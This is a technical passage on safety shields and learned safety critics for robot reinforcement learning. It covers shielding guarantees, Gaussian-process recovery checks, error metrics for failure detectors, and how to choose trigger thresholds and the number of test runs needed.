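Memory does not solve the problem completely. Suppose the robot goes left or right at random with equal probability, and each side offers a safe action and an unsafe one that always causes a violation. The risk limit is 50%. A policy that takes the unsafe action on only one side meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always causes a violation. When the robot goes left and proposes the unsafe action, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield permits the unsafe action on both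 sides, it lets through the policy that always causes a violation. If it blocks the unsafe action on either side, it interferes with a policy that met the limit.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves every acceptable policy alone. They use *permissiveness* to mean how much a shield leaves alone. At a limit of exactly 0, the classical shield achieves both goals. Over-triggering can therefore be unavoidable even with a perfect model if the designer tolerates some risk but requires a guarantee that every policy stays within the limit.

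The optimistic shield does not preserve the guarantee. It permits reckless choices on both sides of the example because each choice, taken alone, stays within the account. The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst case for every path the robot did not take. It preserves the guarantee but was overly conservative in the experiments.

Heck and colleagues' more useful proposal starts with the classical shield and adds permissions one at a time. Each permission allows one choice after a specific history, taken from the task policy's recorded runs. Before adding a permission, the program calculates the risk of the worst policy the enlarged shield would permit, and rejects the permission if that risk exceeds the limit. In the left-right example, the shield would permit recklessness on whichever side came first in the recordings and block it on the other.

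The *offline* version uses existing recordings, while the *online* version collects them as it runs. The online shield blocks a risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode onwards. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield mid-episode would break the guarantee, because the shield could then permit the risky choice on whichever side the robot happened to go.

They tested the shields on small simulated tasks. The table gives results for task policies trained only for reward. In each cell, the first figure is the probability of a violation and the second is the share of the policy's choices that the shield permitted:

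| Task and risk limit | No shield | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% / all | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10.0% / 20% | 10.0% / 20% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% / all | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / all | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Battery management, 5% | 47.9% / all | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / all | 4.7% / 84% | 5.0% / 85% |

In these three rows, the additive shield behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. The classical shield prevented every violation but overruled the corridor policy 98% of the time. The online and offline shields used the tolerated risk to permit more choices, but they were not always the most permissive. When a drone policy chose actions at random under a 20% limit, the additive shield permitted 84% of choices with a violation probability of 5.2%, while the online and offline shields each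 permitted 72%.

The share of choices a shield permits does not measure task success, because the shield might permit 85% of choices and still block the one the robot needs to finish its task.

### Recovery shielding with Gaussian processes

A program can calculate the risk in every state only if the number of states is small enough. Heck and colleagues' largest model had about 87,000 states. Dividing each joint's position and speed into ten levels for a six-jointed arm would give $10^{12}$ states. An alternative is to check only the robot's current state, by predicting whether one particular recovery policy could still bring the robot to safety.

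*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) takes this approach. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, which is larger where there is less data. The model learns from the robot's own experience how each action changes the state. The recovery policy is a simple linear controller. The designer must also supply an *invariant set*, a region of safe states that the robot never leaves while this controller is running.

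A state is *recoverable* if the robot can take the task policy's proposed action, hand over to the recovery policy, and reach the invariant set within $N$ steps without a violation on the way. $N$ is the *recovery horizon*. Because the outcome is uncertain, the method sets an allowance $\varepsilon_t$ for each step and requires the probability of failure to be no greater than that. The check at each step works as follows:

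1. Predict the next $N$ states, each with an ellipsoid around it that should contain the true state with probability $1 - \varepsilon_t$.
2. Check that every ellipsoid lies entirely within the safe states and that the last one lies within the invariant set.
3. Run the task policy's action if both conditions hold, and the recovery policy otherwise.

A short horizon can cause over-triggering. The USB plug from the earlier examples needs four steps of braking to stop from full speed. If the invariant set contains only states where the plug is at rest, a three-step horizon makes the switch trigger whenever the plug moves at full speed, even far from the keep-out region. A longer horizon avoids this but takes more computation. Goodall reports that extending the horizon beyond a certain length makes no significant difference to the shield.

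### What a whole-run guarantee costs at each step

Goodall obtains a limit for the whole run from the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If the allowances for all steps add up to $\varepsilon$, the risk of the run is at most $\varepsilon$. For a total risk of 0.05 over 500 steps, equal allowances give

$$
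\varepsilon_t = \frac{0.05}{500} = 0.0001.
$$

This requirement is strict. In the three-action example, even the safest action has a risk of 0.01, a hundred times the limit, so a rule that compared each action's risk with the limit would block all three.

A smaller allowance also enlarges the safety margin. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts where the plug will stop with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The chance of overshooting by more than 1.64 standard deviations is 5%, so a 5% allowance needs a margin of 3.3 mm. A 0.01% allowance needs 3.72 standard deviations, or 7.4 mm. Since the plug takes 8 mm to stop, recovery has to start 15.4 mm from the keep-out region instead of 11.3 mm. If the slot is 13 mm from the region, the task policy can no longer approach the slot at full speed.

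The union bound can be close to the true probability of failure. If failures at different steps were independent and each had a probability of exactly 0.0001, the probability of at least one would be 4.9%, compared with the bound of 5%. But most steps of a real run carry much less risk than their allowance, and the shield does not transfer the unused part to the few steps that need it. The checks also overlap, so the bound can count one possible accident several times. Runs with no fixed end are harder to handle, because the allowances have to keep shrinking for their sum to stay finite.

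Checking such small probabilities by simulation also takes a lot of computation. By a formula that Goodall cites, a shield would have to simulate about 46,000 recoveries at every time step, with no failures, to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0001. Goodall's method calculates the ellipsoids directly, so a smaller allowance requires no extra computation.

In all ten of Goodall's simulated tasks, the robot had no recorded violations at the end of training. The effect on task reward varied widely. A cart rewarded for moving while balancing a pole scored 30.7 with the shield. It scored 152.0 with a method that limits violations only on average, but that method failed in 2% of episodes. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the allowance was 0.0001 for each of 1,000 steps, or 0.10 in total. The shield intervened at every step, so the task policy never acted.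 The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the linear recovery policy and the small invariant set, so a larger allowance alone might not have helped.

### Shielding with a model learned during training

Goodall's robot violated the safety limits early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data. A shield that relies on a learned model is least reliable at this stage, when the task policy is also at its worst.

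Brorholt and colleagues studied this problem in MDPs. They assume the designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. Their *adaptive shield* counts outcomes as the robot acts, estimates a range for each outcome's probability, and every 1,000 episodes recalculates which actions to permit. It normally permits an action if the robot can then survive the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it applies the additive test with a slack of 0.01.

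Because the risk is known only as a range, the designer must choose which of the two errors is more acceptable. Suppose the data puts an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses 30% and blocks the action, which is over-triggering if the true risk is 12%. An *optimistic* interpretation uses 10% and permits the action, which misses the danger if the true risk is 28%.

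The robust version was the default. In one of the five simulated tasks, the robot visits checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Averaged over 100 training runs, the final policies performed as follows:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, learned model | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| True model | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The adaptive shield was about as safe as the one calculated from the true probabilities, but the robot earned less than half as much reward with the adaptive shield. In most of the tasks, both shields also had about the same number of violations during training. Not knowing the probabilities mainly reduced the robot's task performance in this example.

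A robust shield can also make the robot less safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The robot had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the estimate of that route's risk was precise. Less familiar routes had wide ranges of estimated risk, so they looked worse under the robust interpretation. The shield then kept the robot on the mediocre route, even where a safer one may have existed. To reduce this effect, Brorholt and colleagues let the robot take a random action 5% of the time, including actions the shield would block. This gathers the missing data, but the shield then doesn't control every step of training.

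The length of the shield's look-ahead also affects safety and reward. In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, shields with a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer permitted the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. In the gravity task, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

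### How a wrong model causes both errors

A small error in the model can reverse a decision, because it accumulates over the look-ahead. Suppose a shield requires the risk over the next 100 steps to be at most 5%, and that a walking robot has the same chance of a fatal slip at every step:

| Modelled slip chance | True slip chance | Modelled risk | True risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 4.9% | 9.5% | Permitted, danger missed |
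| 0.10% | 0.05% | 9.5% | 4.9% | Blocked unnecessarily |

In 1,000 recorded steps, the robot would slip an average of 0.5 times at the lower rate and once at the higher rate, so 1,000 steps are far too few to tell the two rates apart.

A correct proof can't make up for an error in the model. Heck and colleagues guarantee that, if the model's probabilities are right, the risk of a whole run stays within the limit for any task policy. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so an individual run can still end in a violation. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards missing from the model, such as a cable the designer never included among the states, and it doesn't ensure that the robot can finish its task.

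Goodall's guarantee also requires that the robot start in the invariant set, that the recovery policy keep it there, and that the robot's motion change smoothly with its state and action. The Gaussian process's stated uncertainty must cover its real errors. The chance that this last condition fails adds to the allowed risk, so if the model has a 5% chance of being miscalibrated and the allowed risk is 5%, the overall bound on violations is 10%.

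The calculation also assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve. Goodall tested this by simulation and concluded that it broadly holds. In one obstacle-avoidance task, however, 13 of the 21 predicted steps failed the test, including all of the last nine. With 5,000 samples per step, the test can detect deviations too small to matter, and the approximate sampling method may have caused some of the deviations. But even small deviations can matter when the allowance is 0.0001, because it depends on the far edge of the curve, where a slightly wrong shape can make the calculated probability several times too high or too low.

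Brorholt and colleagues' default estimator gives no statistical guarantee. They also tested an estimator whose ranges contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, which was 90% in their experiments. This estimator needs more data to narrow its ranges, and they sometimes stayed too wide for the shield's normal test, so the shield relied on the additive fallback.

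## Measuring missed dangers and false alarms on recorded runs

A designer can calculate the risk a shield permits if its model is correct, but can only measure how often a learned critic is wrong. The usual test applies the critic to *held-out* runs, which are recorded runs that nobody used to train it:

1. Run the task policy with recovery disabled until there are enough safe and failing runs.
2. Label each run by whether a violation occurred, and mark the step at which it occurred.
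3. Compute the critic's score at every step and compare it with the trigger threshold.
4. Sort the runs into four groups and count them.

| | Score exceeds the threshold at some step | Score never exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failing run | Hit | Miss |
| Safe run | False alarm | Correct silence |

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) both count this way. They label a run as failing when the robot doesn't complete its task, whether or not it harmed anything, so their error rates don't directly apply to violations. They also count an alarm at any step of a failing run as a hit, even if it comes too late for recovery.

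The designer should fix the threshold before the test, using other runs. Shithil and Liu chose theirs on 50 successful and 50 failing runs and collected separate runs for evaluation. *Foresight* (2026) instead reports whichever of several settings has the best cross-validated result, which tends to make a detector look slightly better than it is.

The safe runs should include some that look unusual. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests detectors in altered scenes, where the robot sometimes still succeeds. Two detectors that flag unfamiliar camera images raised no alarm in 58% and 54% of successful runs, compared with 81% for the paper's own detector. This difference would not have appeared if every safe run in the test set had looked familiar.

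Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a critic catches 41 of 50 failing runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate is about 69% to 90%. Even a critic that misses none of the 50 could have a true miss rate of almost 6%.

### The rates and what they hide

Two rates summarize the four counts. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of failing runs that the critic catches, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of safe runs that it leaves alone:

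$$
\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad
\text{TNR} = \frac{\text{correct silences}}{\text{correct silences} + \text{false alarms}}.
$$

The miss rate is 1 − TPR and the false alarm rate is 1 − TNR.

The true positive rate does not show when the alarms came. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a detector that monitors the internal activity of a robot's task policy. In one set of simulated tasks, it caught 99% of failures, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. A switch triggered that late could not have prevented a dropped object.

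An alarm based only on elapsed time can have a high true positive rate. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful attempts. If failing runs continue until the time limit, this rule can detect nearly all of them, with false alarms on about 5% of successful attempts. But its median alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, depending on the task.

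The true negative rate does not measure how much a false alarm disrupts a run. A safe run with one brief interruption and a safe run that spends half its time in recovery each count as one false alarm.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failing runs the critic catches and the share of safe runs it leaves uninterrupted. It prevents a critic from scoring well just because most test runs are safe, but it hides which error the critic makes. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 could mean that the critic catches every failing run and interrupts half of the safe ones, or that it interrupts no safe runs and misses half of the failing ones. A critic that always triggers and one that never does both score 0.5.

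*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank runs across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Foresight* scores each run by its highest score at any step. This can favour a critic when failing runs last longer, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. To avoid this problem in one simulator, Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames, where run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50.

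*Detection time* is the step of the first alarm divided by the length of the run. A switch that triggers at the first step of every run gets the lowest possible value, so a low detection time alone does not show that a switch is good. If the average includes only detected failures, a switch can also score lower by missing failures that develop late. *ReAP* (2026) therefore gives each missed failure a detection time of 1, the worst possible value.

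Neither version measures how much time remains before the violation. *RAFAIL* (2026) comes closer by marking the moment of failure by hand and reporting the alarm's delay from that moment, with negative values for early alarms.

### When recovery hides the answer

Runs recorded with recovery enabled are hard to label because they don't show what the task policy would have done after the switch triggered. Suppose a switch triggers in 100 runs and all of them end safely. The robot might have been about to crash in 90 of those runs or in none. Labelling all 100 as safe would count any needed alarms as false alarms, and labelling them all as failing would count any needless alarms as hits. The designer can still count violations that occurred without an alarm, but can't calculate a miss rate without knowing how many alarms were needed.

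In simulation, the designer can estimate whether an alarm was needed by using restarts like the 128,340 run by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. The designer saves the state when the switch triggers and continues from it repeatedly, sometimes with the switch off and sometimes with the recovery policy in control. If 15 of 20 restarts with the switch off end in a violation, the estimated chance that the alarm was needed is 75%. If only 2 of 20 restarts with the recovery policy end in a violation, the alarm also came early enough for recovery to usually succeed. These estimates apply only to the task policy used in the restarts, so the designer has to rerun the restarts after that policy changes.

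An operator can rarely restore a physical robot to exactly the same state. They can return the arm to its starting position, but a block that was sliding or a plug that was half jammed will not be in quite the same place or moving at the same speed.

Engineers can instead record the real run and simulate only what would have happened without the intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this method for self-driving cars. When a trained operator took over from the automated driver, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if the operator had not intervened. The simulation started from the recorded movements of the car and the other road users, which made it more realistic than an invented scene, but everything after the takeover was still a prediction.

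Contact between objects is particularly hard to predict. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a simulated copy of a robot's workspace from 100 photographs to collect failures without endangering the real arm. The copy reproduces what the camera sees and how the arm moves, but not the physics of contact. It predicted success for 8% of the real robot's grasp failures. Using such a simulator to label alarms would therefore mark some needed alarms as false.

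The remaining option is to let the physical robot fail, which risks damage. An operator who stops the run early reduces the risk but cuts the recording short. In Ahmed and colleagues' hardware tests, the operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames showed the failure. In comparable simulated runs, 64–66% of the frames did.

The main detector's AUROC was 0.70 on one hardware task and 0.60 on the other, and both confidence intervals included chance. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the small number of hardware attempts explained these results by cutting their simulated data to the same size. The median AUROC in simulation was still 0.86 to 1.00, so they attribute the gap to the short hardware recordings.

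### Results for familiar and shifted conditions

In their October 2026 paper on the USB arm, Shithil and Liu compared several safety critics on recorded runs of three tasks. In the first, a simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In the second, also simulated, the arm must carry a square nut to a peg and push it on. Dropping the nut, carrying it out of reach or jamming it counts as a violation. The third task is USB insertion on the physical robot.

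Shithil and Liu gave the critics comparable inputs, labels and training budgets. The conventional critic produces a single risk score. The ensemble consists of five separately trained critics and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. SEVI's critic estimates risk and uncertainty together.

They tested each critic under familiar conditions and under *distribution shift*, where conditions differ from those in the training data. For the block task, they changed the camera angles and the position of the stack. For the nut task, they moved the nut and the peg. For the USB task, they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. In each cell below, the first figure is the true positive rate and the second is the true negative rate:

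| Task | Conditions | Conventional critic | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Familiar | 77% / 93% | 86% / 95% | 92% / 94% |
| Block | Shifted | 61% / 71% | 63% / 85% | 73% / 88% |
| Nut | Familiar | 23% / 81% | 39% / 89% | 66% / 83% |
| Nut | Shifted | 38% / 59% | 34% / 85% | 48% / 83% |
| USB | Familiar | 58% / 81% | 82% / 75% | 82% / 86% |
| USB | Shifted | 51% / 65% | 43% / 85% | 57% / 91% |

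Under familiar conditions, the conventional critic caught only 23% of the failing nut runs and raised false alarms in 19% of the safe ones, so its alarms carried almost no information about whether a run would fail. Under shifted conditions, it caught 38% of failing runs but raised false alarms in 41% of safe ones, so it triggered more often without getting better at recognizing danger. Shithil and Liu explain that the nut task is the hardest because the robot can fail while grasping, carrying or inserting the nut.

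SEVI had the highest balanced accuracy in every row, but it still missed about half of the failing nut runs under shifted conditions. On the USB task, the shift raised its miss rate from 18% to 43% while its false alarm rate fell from 14% to 9%. The drop in balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.74 doesn't show that only the miss rate got worse. The critic triggered less often in unfamiliar conditions, even though its uncertainty trigger is meant to catch them.

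The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the uncertainty trigger. Without it, SEVI's rates on the familiar USB task were 52% and 80%. Adding a second trigger to the same critic, with the same risk threshold, can't reduce the number of alarms, so the fall in false alarms from 20% to 14% must have another cause, such as a different threshold or a separately trained critic.

SEVI's detection time on the USB task was 0.26, compared with 0.28 for the conventional critic. On a 120-step run, the first alarms would come at about steps 31 and 34. These figures don't show whether either alarm would leave enough time for recovery.

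### How many alarms are needed

A robot in use may fail much less often than the runs in a test set do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new runs would fail without intervention, and SEVI keeps its familiar-condition rates on the USB task, catching 82% of failing runs and leaving 86% of safe runs uninterrupted. It would catch 41 failing runs, miss 9, and interrupt 133 safe runs. Only 41 of its 174 alarms, or about 24%, would be needed.

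In general, if a share $p$ of runs would fail, the share of alarms that are needed is

$$
\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}.
$$

With the same two rates, the result depends strongly on $p$:

| Runs that would fail, out of 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 410 | 90 | 70 | 85% |
| 50 | 41 | 9 | 133 | 24% |
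| 10 | 8 | 2 | 139 | 6% |

A test set with equal numbers of safe and failing runs suggests results like those in the first row. As the task policy improves during training, the robot fails less often and its results move towards the last row, so a growing share of alarms is unneeded even if the critic's error rates stay the same.

A switch can still be worthwhile when most of its alarms are unneeded. With 50 failing runs in 1,000, it prevents at most 41 violations and triggers 133 needless recoveries. If every recovery works, the switch is worth using when a violation is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless recovery. A violation that breaks a motherboard probably meets that condition, but one that only loses a few seconds may not.

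Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered a case where the only benefit of an alarm is the time saved by stopping a failing run early and resetting the robot. They calculated that, with a task policy that rarely failed, even an idealized detector could raise false alarms in only 2.0–3.3% of cases before needless resets took more time than early stops saved. SEVI's false-alarm rate of 14% would be far too high by that standard.

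### Counting steps or counting runs

A false alarm rate per step can look tiny and still be a problem, because the switch makes a decision at every step. If a critic raises a false alarm with probability $q$ at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one in $n$ steps is

$$
1 - (1-q)^n.
$$

With a false alarm rate of $q = 0.001$ per step and runs of $n = 300$ steps, the critic interrupts about 26% of safe runs, even though it is correct on 99.9% of safe steps. Keeping interruptions to 5% of safe runs would require a false alarm rate of about 0.017% per step.

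Real errors tend to cluster because the robot's state changes little from one step to the next. If false alarms still occurred on 0.1% of steps but came in blocks of ten, only about 3% of runs would contain one. The per-step rate is the same whether errors are clustered or scattered, so the designer needs to count interrupted runs directly.

Counting steps can also exaggerate how well a critic detects danger. In Ahmed and colleagues' simulated runs, about two-thirds of the frames in a failing run came after the failure began, so a step-by-step hit rate would mostly measure whether the detector recognized a failure that had already begun.

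### Requiring several alarms in a row

A designer can filter out brief errors by triggering recovery only after several consecutive high scores, as Ahmed and colleagues do in their sparse-features detector. The detector takes its input from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that translates the task policy's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ahmed and colleagues keep the features whose activity reliably matches a recognizable event, such as the gripper being about to close. The detector tracks which of these are active and for how long, and combines this into one failure score.

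The detector raises an alarm only when its score stays above the threshold for three consecutive frames. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful runs used for fitting would produce a false alarm. In the simulated tests where the detector caught 99% of failures, it raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A comparison detector that read the policy's full internal activity caught 95% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Both detectors used the same alarm rule, so the tests don't show how many false alarms the rule prevented.

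Requiring three high scores in a row would prevent nearly all false alarms if errors were independent. With a 1% chance of a false high score at each step, about 95% of 300-step runs would contain at least one, but only about 0.03% would contain three in a row. However, a misleading shadow or an unusual camera view can last for many frames, and then the rule only delays the false alarm.

Requiring $k$ consecutive high scores delays the alarm by at least $k - 1$ steps. For the USB plug in the earlier examples, which covers 4 mm per step and needs 8 mm to stop, a three-step rule has these effects:

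| Distance at first high score | Distance at alarm | Can recovery still work? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 12 mm | Yes |
| 16 mm | 8 mm | Just |
| 12 mm | 4 mm | No |

The delay is longer if the score fluctuates. If each step in a dangerous state independently has an 80% chance of producing a high score, the first three scores will all be high only 51% of the time. The designer should therefore apply the complete alarm rule when counting hits and misses, and measure the distance or time remaining when the alarm triggers.

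### A good ranking does not choose a threshold

Ahmed and Begum report an AUROC of 99.3% for TAIL-Safe, a monitor for robot policies that imitate human demonstrations. At each step, it checks whether the target object is in view, whether it looks like the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network called WeightNet combines the three results, giving visibility more weight during the approach and grasp quality more weight near contact. A critic then estimates the worst combined result over the rest of the run.

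In the original, high values mean safety. With the sign reversed, scores above 0 mean danger, and the trigger threshold is 0. At that threshold, the critic classified 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe.

Those low error rates depend on the threshold, which the AUROC does not determine. Adding 2 to every score would leave their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But because the scores lie roughly between −1 and 1, they would then all be above 0, and the switch would trigger at every step.

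When Ahmed and Begum replaced WeightNet with equal weights for the three checks, the combined score still had an AUROC of 93.5% on 270 simulated runs. At its threshold, it flagged all 118 failing runs but also all 152 safe ones. That AUROC implies that another threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 82% on the same runs.

In the opposite case, the critic's ranking is so poor that no threshold helps. Ahmed and Begum also tried using disagreement between five copies of the task policy as a risk score, but its AUROC was only 52.5%. The copies tended to choose the same wrong action. A designer who sees many errors at one threshold should check the AUROC before deciding whether to move the threshold or replace the critic.

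It's unclear whether TAIL-Safe's 99.3% refers to states or runs. The paper gives it for individual states, while Ahmed and Begum's project page gives it for whole runs and reports 96.2% for states. The paper also reports no false alarms at run level, despite a false alarm rate of 1.58% on safe steps. Runs averaged 100 steps, so if errors were independent, that rate would interrupt about 80% of safe runs. Both false alarm figures can be correct only if the errors all fell in runs that later failed, or if one high score was not enough to flag a run.

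An excellent AUROC also doesn't show whether the robot has time to respond. Ahmed and Begum give the warning time as 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, in one place and as 23 milliseconds in another. The robot receives a command every 50 milliseconds, so 410 milliseconds allows several corrective actions, but 23 milliseconds may not allow any.

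## Finding the thresholds at which the robot is both safe and useful

To choose a threshold, a designer has to run the robot with the switch active at several thresholds and count the outcomes, because a critic's error rates on recorded runs don't measure how often the robot will finish its job once the switch is on.

### The usable operating region

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the share of runs with a violation when the trigger threshold is $\varepsilon$, and $S(\varepsilon)$ the share in which the robot finishes its task without one. The designer chooses $v$, the highest acceptable violation rate, and $s$, the lowest acceptable success rate. The usable operating region is then

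$$
U = \{\, \varepsilon : V(\varepsilon) \le v \ \text{ and } \ S(\varepsilon) \ge s \,\}.
$$

In the simplest case, raising the threshold makes violations more common. It also makes successes more common, until missed dangers ruin more runs than unneeded interventions did. The region is then a single range. The success limit sets its lower end, and the violation limit usually sets its upper end. One of the walking robots below doesn't follow this pattern.

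Runs with a violation must not count as successes, because some robots can continue after a violation and still finish the task. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers that plan from camera images on five simulated tasks where a violation does not end the run. In one, a jointed arm has to reach a target without crossing forbidden zones. Without a safety filter, the arm reached the target in 81.5% of runs but reached it without a violation in only 8.5%. A designer who counted every arrival would conclude that this controller met a minimum success rate of 80%.

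The range of thresholds at which the robot is both safe and useful is specific to one combination of task policy, critic, recovery policy and task. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each of their tasks and chose values from 0.05 to 0.35. For a block-lifting task with a moving obstacle, they chose 0.35 with one recovery policy and 0.25 with another, using a discount factor of 0.85 for both. When a violation is certain, those thresholds give six and eight steps of warning, respectively. Chance in the tuning may explain part of the difference, but a designer who changes the recovery policy still has to retune the threshold.

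A switch can also have more than one threshold. Shithil and Liu use one for risk and another for uncertainty, so trying five values of each means testing 25 combinations.

### Running the sweep

A *sweep* tests the same system at a series of thresholds:

1. Fix $v$ and $s$ before collecting any results.
2. Define a violation, a success and the time limit, and choose a set of starting positions to use at every threshold.
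3. Choose thresholds across the whole range. Add runs in which the switch never triggers and runs in which it always does.
4. At each setting, log the violations, successes, timeouts and intervention rate.
5. Mark the settings that meet both limits, and test more thresholds near the edges of the region.
6. Choose one setting and confirm it on fresh runs.

Setting the limits before choosing a threshold prevents the designer from adjusting them to suit a favourite threshold. The limits should depend on the job, for example on the cost of a broken motherboard and the number of boards the robot must complete in a day.

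If the robot stays within the violation limit in runs where the switch never triggers, it may not need a switch. If it exceeds the limit even in runs where the switch always triggers, lowering the threshold may not make it safer.

Timeouts need their own column because two settings with 60% success can require opposite changes. If the other 40% of runs are timeouts, the switch is probably triggering too often. If they are violations, it is triggering too rarely or too late, or the recovery policy is failing. The intervention rate helps distinguish these cases and shows whether the switch triggered at all.

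The designer must also decide whether to keep the task policy fixed. With a fixed policy, a threshold sweep needs only test runs. If the policy learns while the switch is active, each threshold produces a different policy, because a robot under a strict switch rarely practises near hazards. The sweep then requires retraining the policy at every threshold.

With retraining, the designer must also decide when to count violations. Shithil and Liu count unsafe events throughout training but measure success on the final policy. A threshold can allow hundreds of accidents during training and still meet a violation limit afterward, so the designer may need a separate limit for each period.

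### A constructed example

In this invented example, a designer tests a fixed task policy in 1,000 runs at each setting, accepts violations in at most 2% of runs, and needs success in at least 80%. Each run ends in a violation, a success or a timeout.

| Threshold | Violations | Successes | Timeouts | Intervention rate | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trigger | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% | No |
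| 0.1 | 0.2% | 35% | 64.8% | 48% | No, too few successes |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 68% | 31.4% | 22% | No, too few successes |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 83% | 15.9% | 10% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1.8% | 88% | 10.2% | 6% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 90% | 6.0% | 3% | No, too many violations |
| Never trigger | 12.0% | 84% | 4.0% | 0% | No, too many violations |

Of the tested thresholds, only 0.3 and 0.4 are both safe and useful. The edges of the safe and useful range lie between tested values. If the rates change linearly between tested thresholds, the range runs from 0.28 to about 0.41, so 0.4 is just inside it. The designer might also test 0.35, which is near the middle of the range.

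Success is highest at a threshold of 0.5, which is outside the range where the robot is both safe and useful. Success is lower when the switch never triggers, because violations end many runs that the robot would otherwise have finished.

The two limits are not enough to choose between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4. Over 1,000 runs, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 turns 57 timeouts into 50 successes and 7 violations, which is an improvement if a violation is less than about eight times as bad as a timeout. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 turns 42 timeouts into 20 successes and 22 violations, which is an improvement only if a violation is less than about twice as bad.

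Small changes to the limits greatly affect which thresholds qualify. None of the tested thresholds qualifies with a violation limit of 1%, and only 0.4 qualifies with a success limit of 85%.

### How many runs the limits require

A designer who sees no violations in 20 runs has learned little about a 2% limit, because a robot with a true violation rate of 2% would produce that result two times in three. The number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence is the smallest $n$ for which such a robot would get through all of them less than 5% of the time:

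$$
(1 - v)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - v)}.
$$

For $v = 0.02$, the right-hand side is 148.3, so the designer needs 149 runs without a violation. Each attempt on the USB arm lasts up to twelve seconds, so the runs would take up to about half an hour of movement, plus the time to reset the connector after each attempt.

If the designer is willing to accept a few violations in the test, the number of runs rises:

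| Violations allowed in the test | Runs needed to support a 2% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

The designer has to choose a row before starting. Adding more runs after each disappointing result gives a bad setting several chances to pass.

A threshold that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If the example's violation rate of 1.1% at threshold 0.3 is exact, the robot has only a 19% chance of completing 149 runs without a violation. At threshold 0.4, where the rate is 1.8%, the chance is 7%. A test would need roughly 1,300 runs to have an 80% chance of confirming that threshold 0.3 meets the limit, and roughly 29,000 for threshold 0.4. If runs are expensive, it may therefore be impossible to confirm that a threshold is acceptable when its violation rate is close to the limit.

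In the example, 1,000 runs per setting are enough to show that the violation rate is below the 2% limit at a threshold of 0.3, but not at 0.4. With 11 violations at 0.3, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%, using a one-sided 95% bound. With 18 violations at 0.4, it could be as high as 2.7%, even though the observed rate is below 2%.

The success limit requires a separate calculation. If the robot succeeds in 124 of 149 runs, or 83%, its true success rate could be as low as about 77%. Supporting an 80% limit at the same observed rate takes more than 400 runs.

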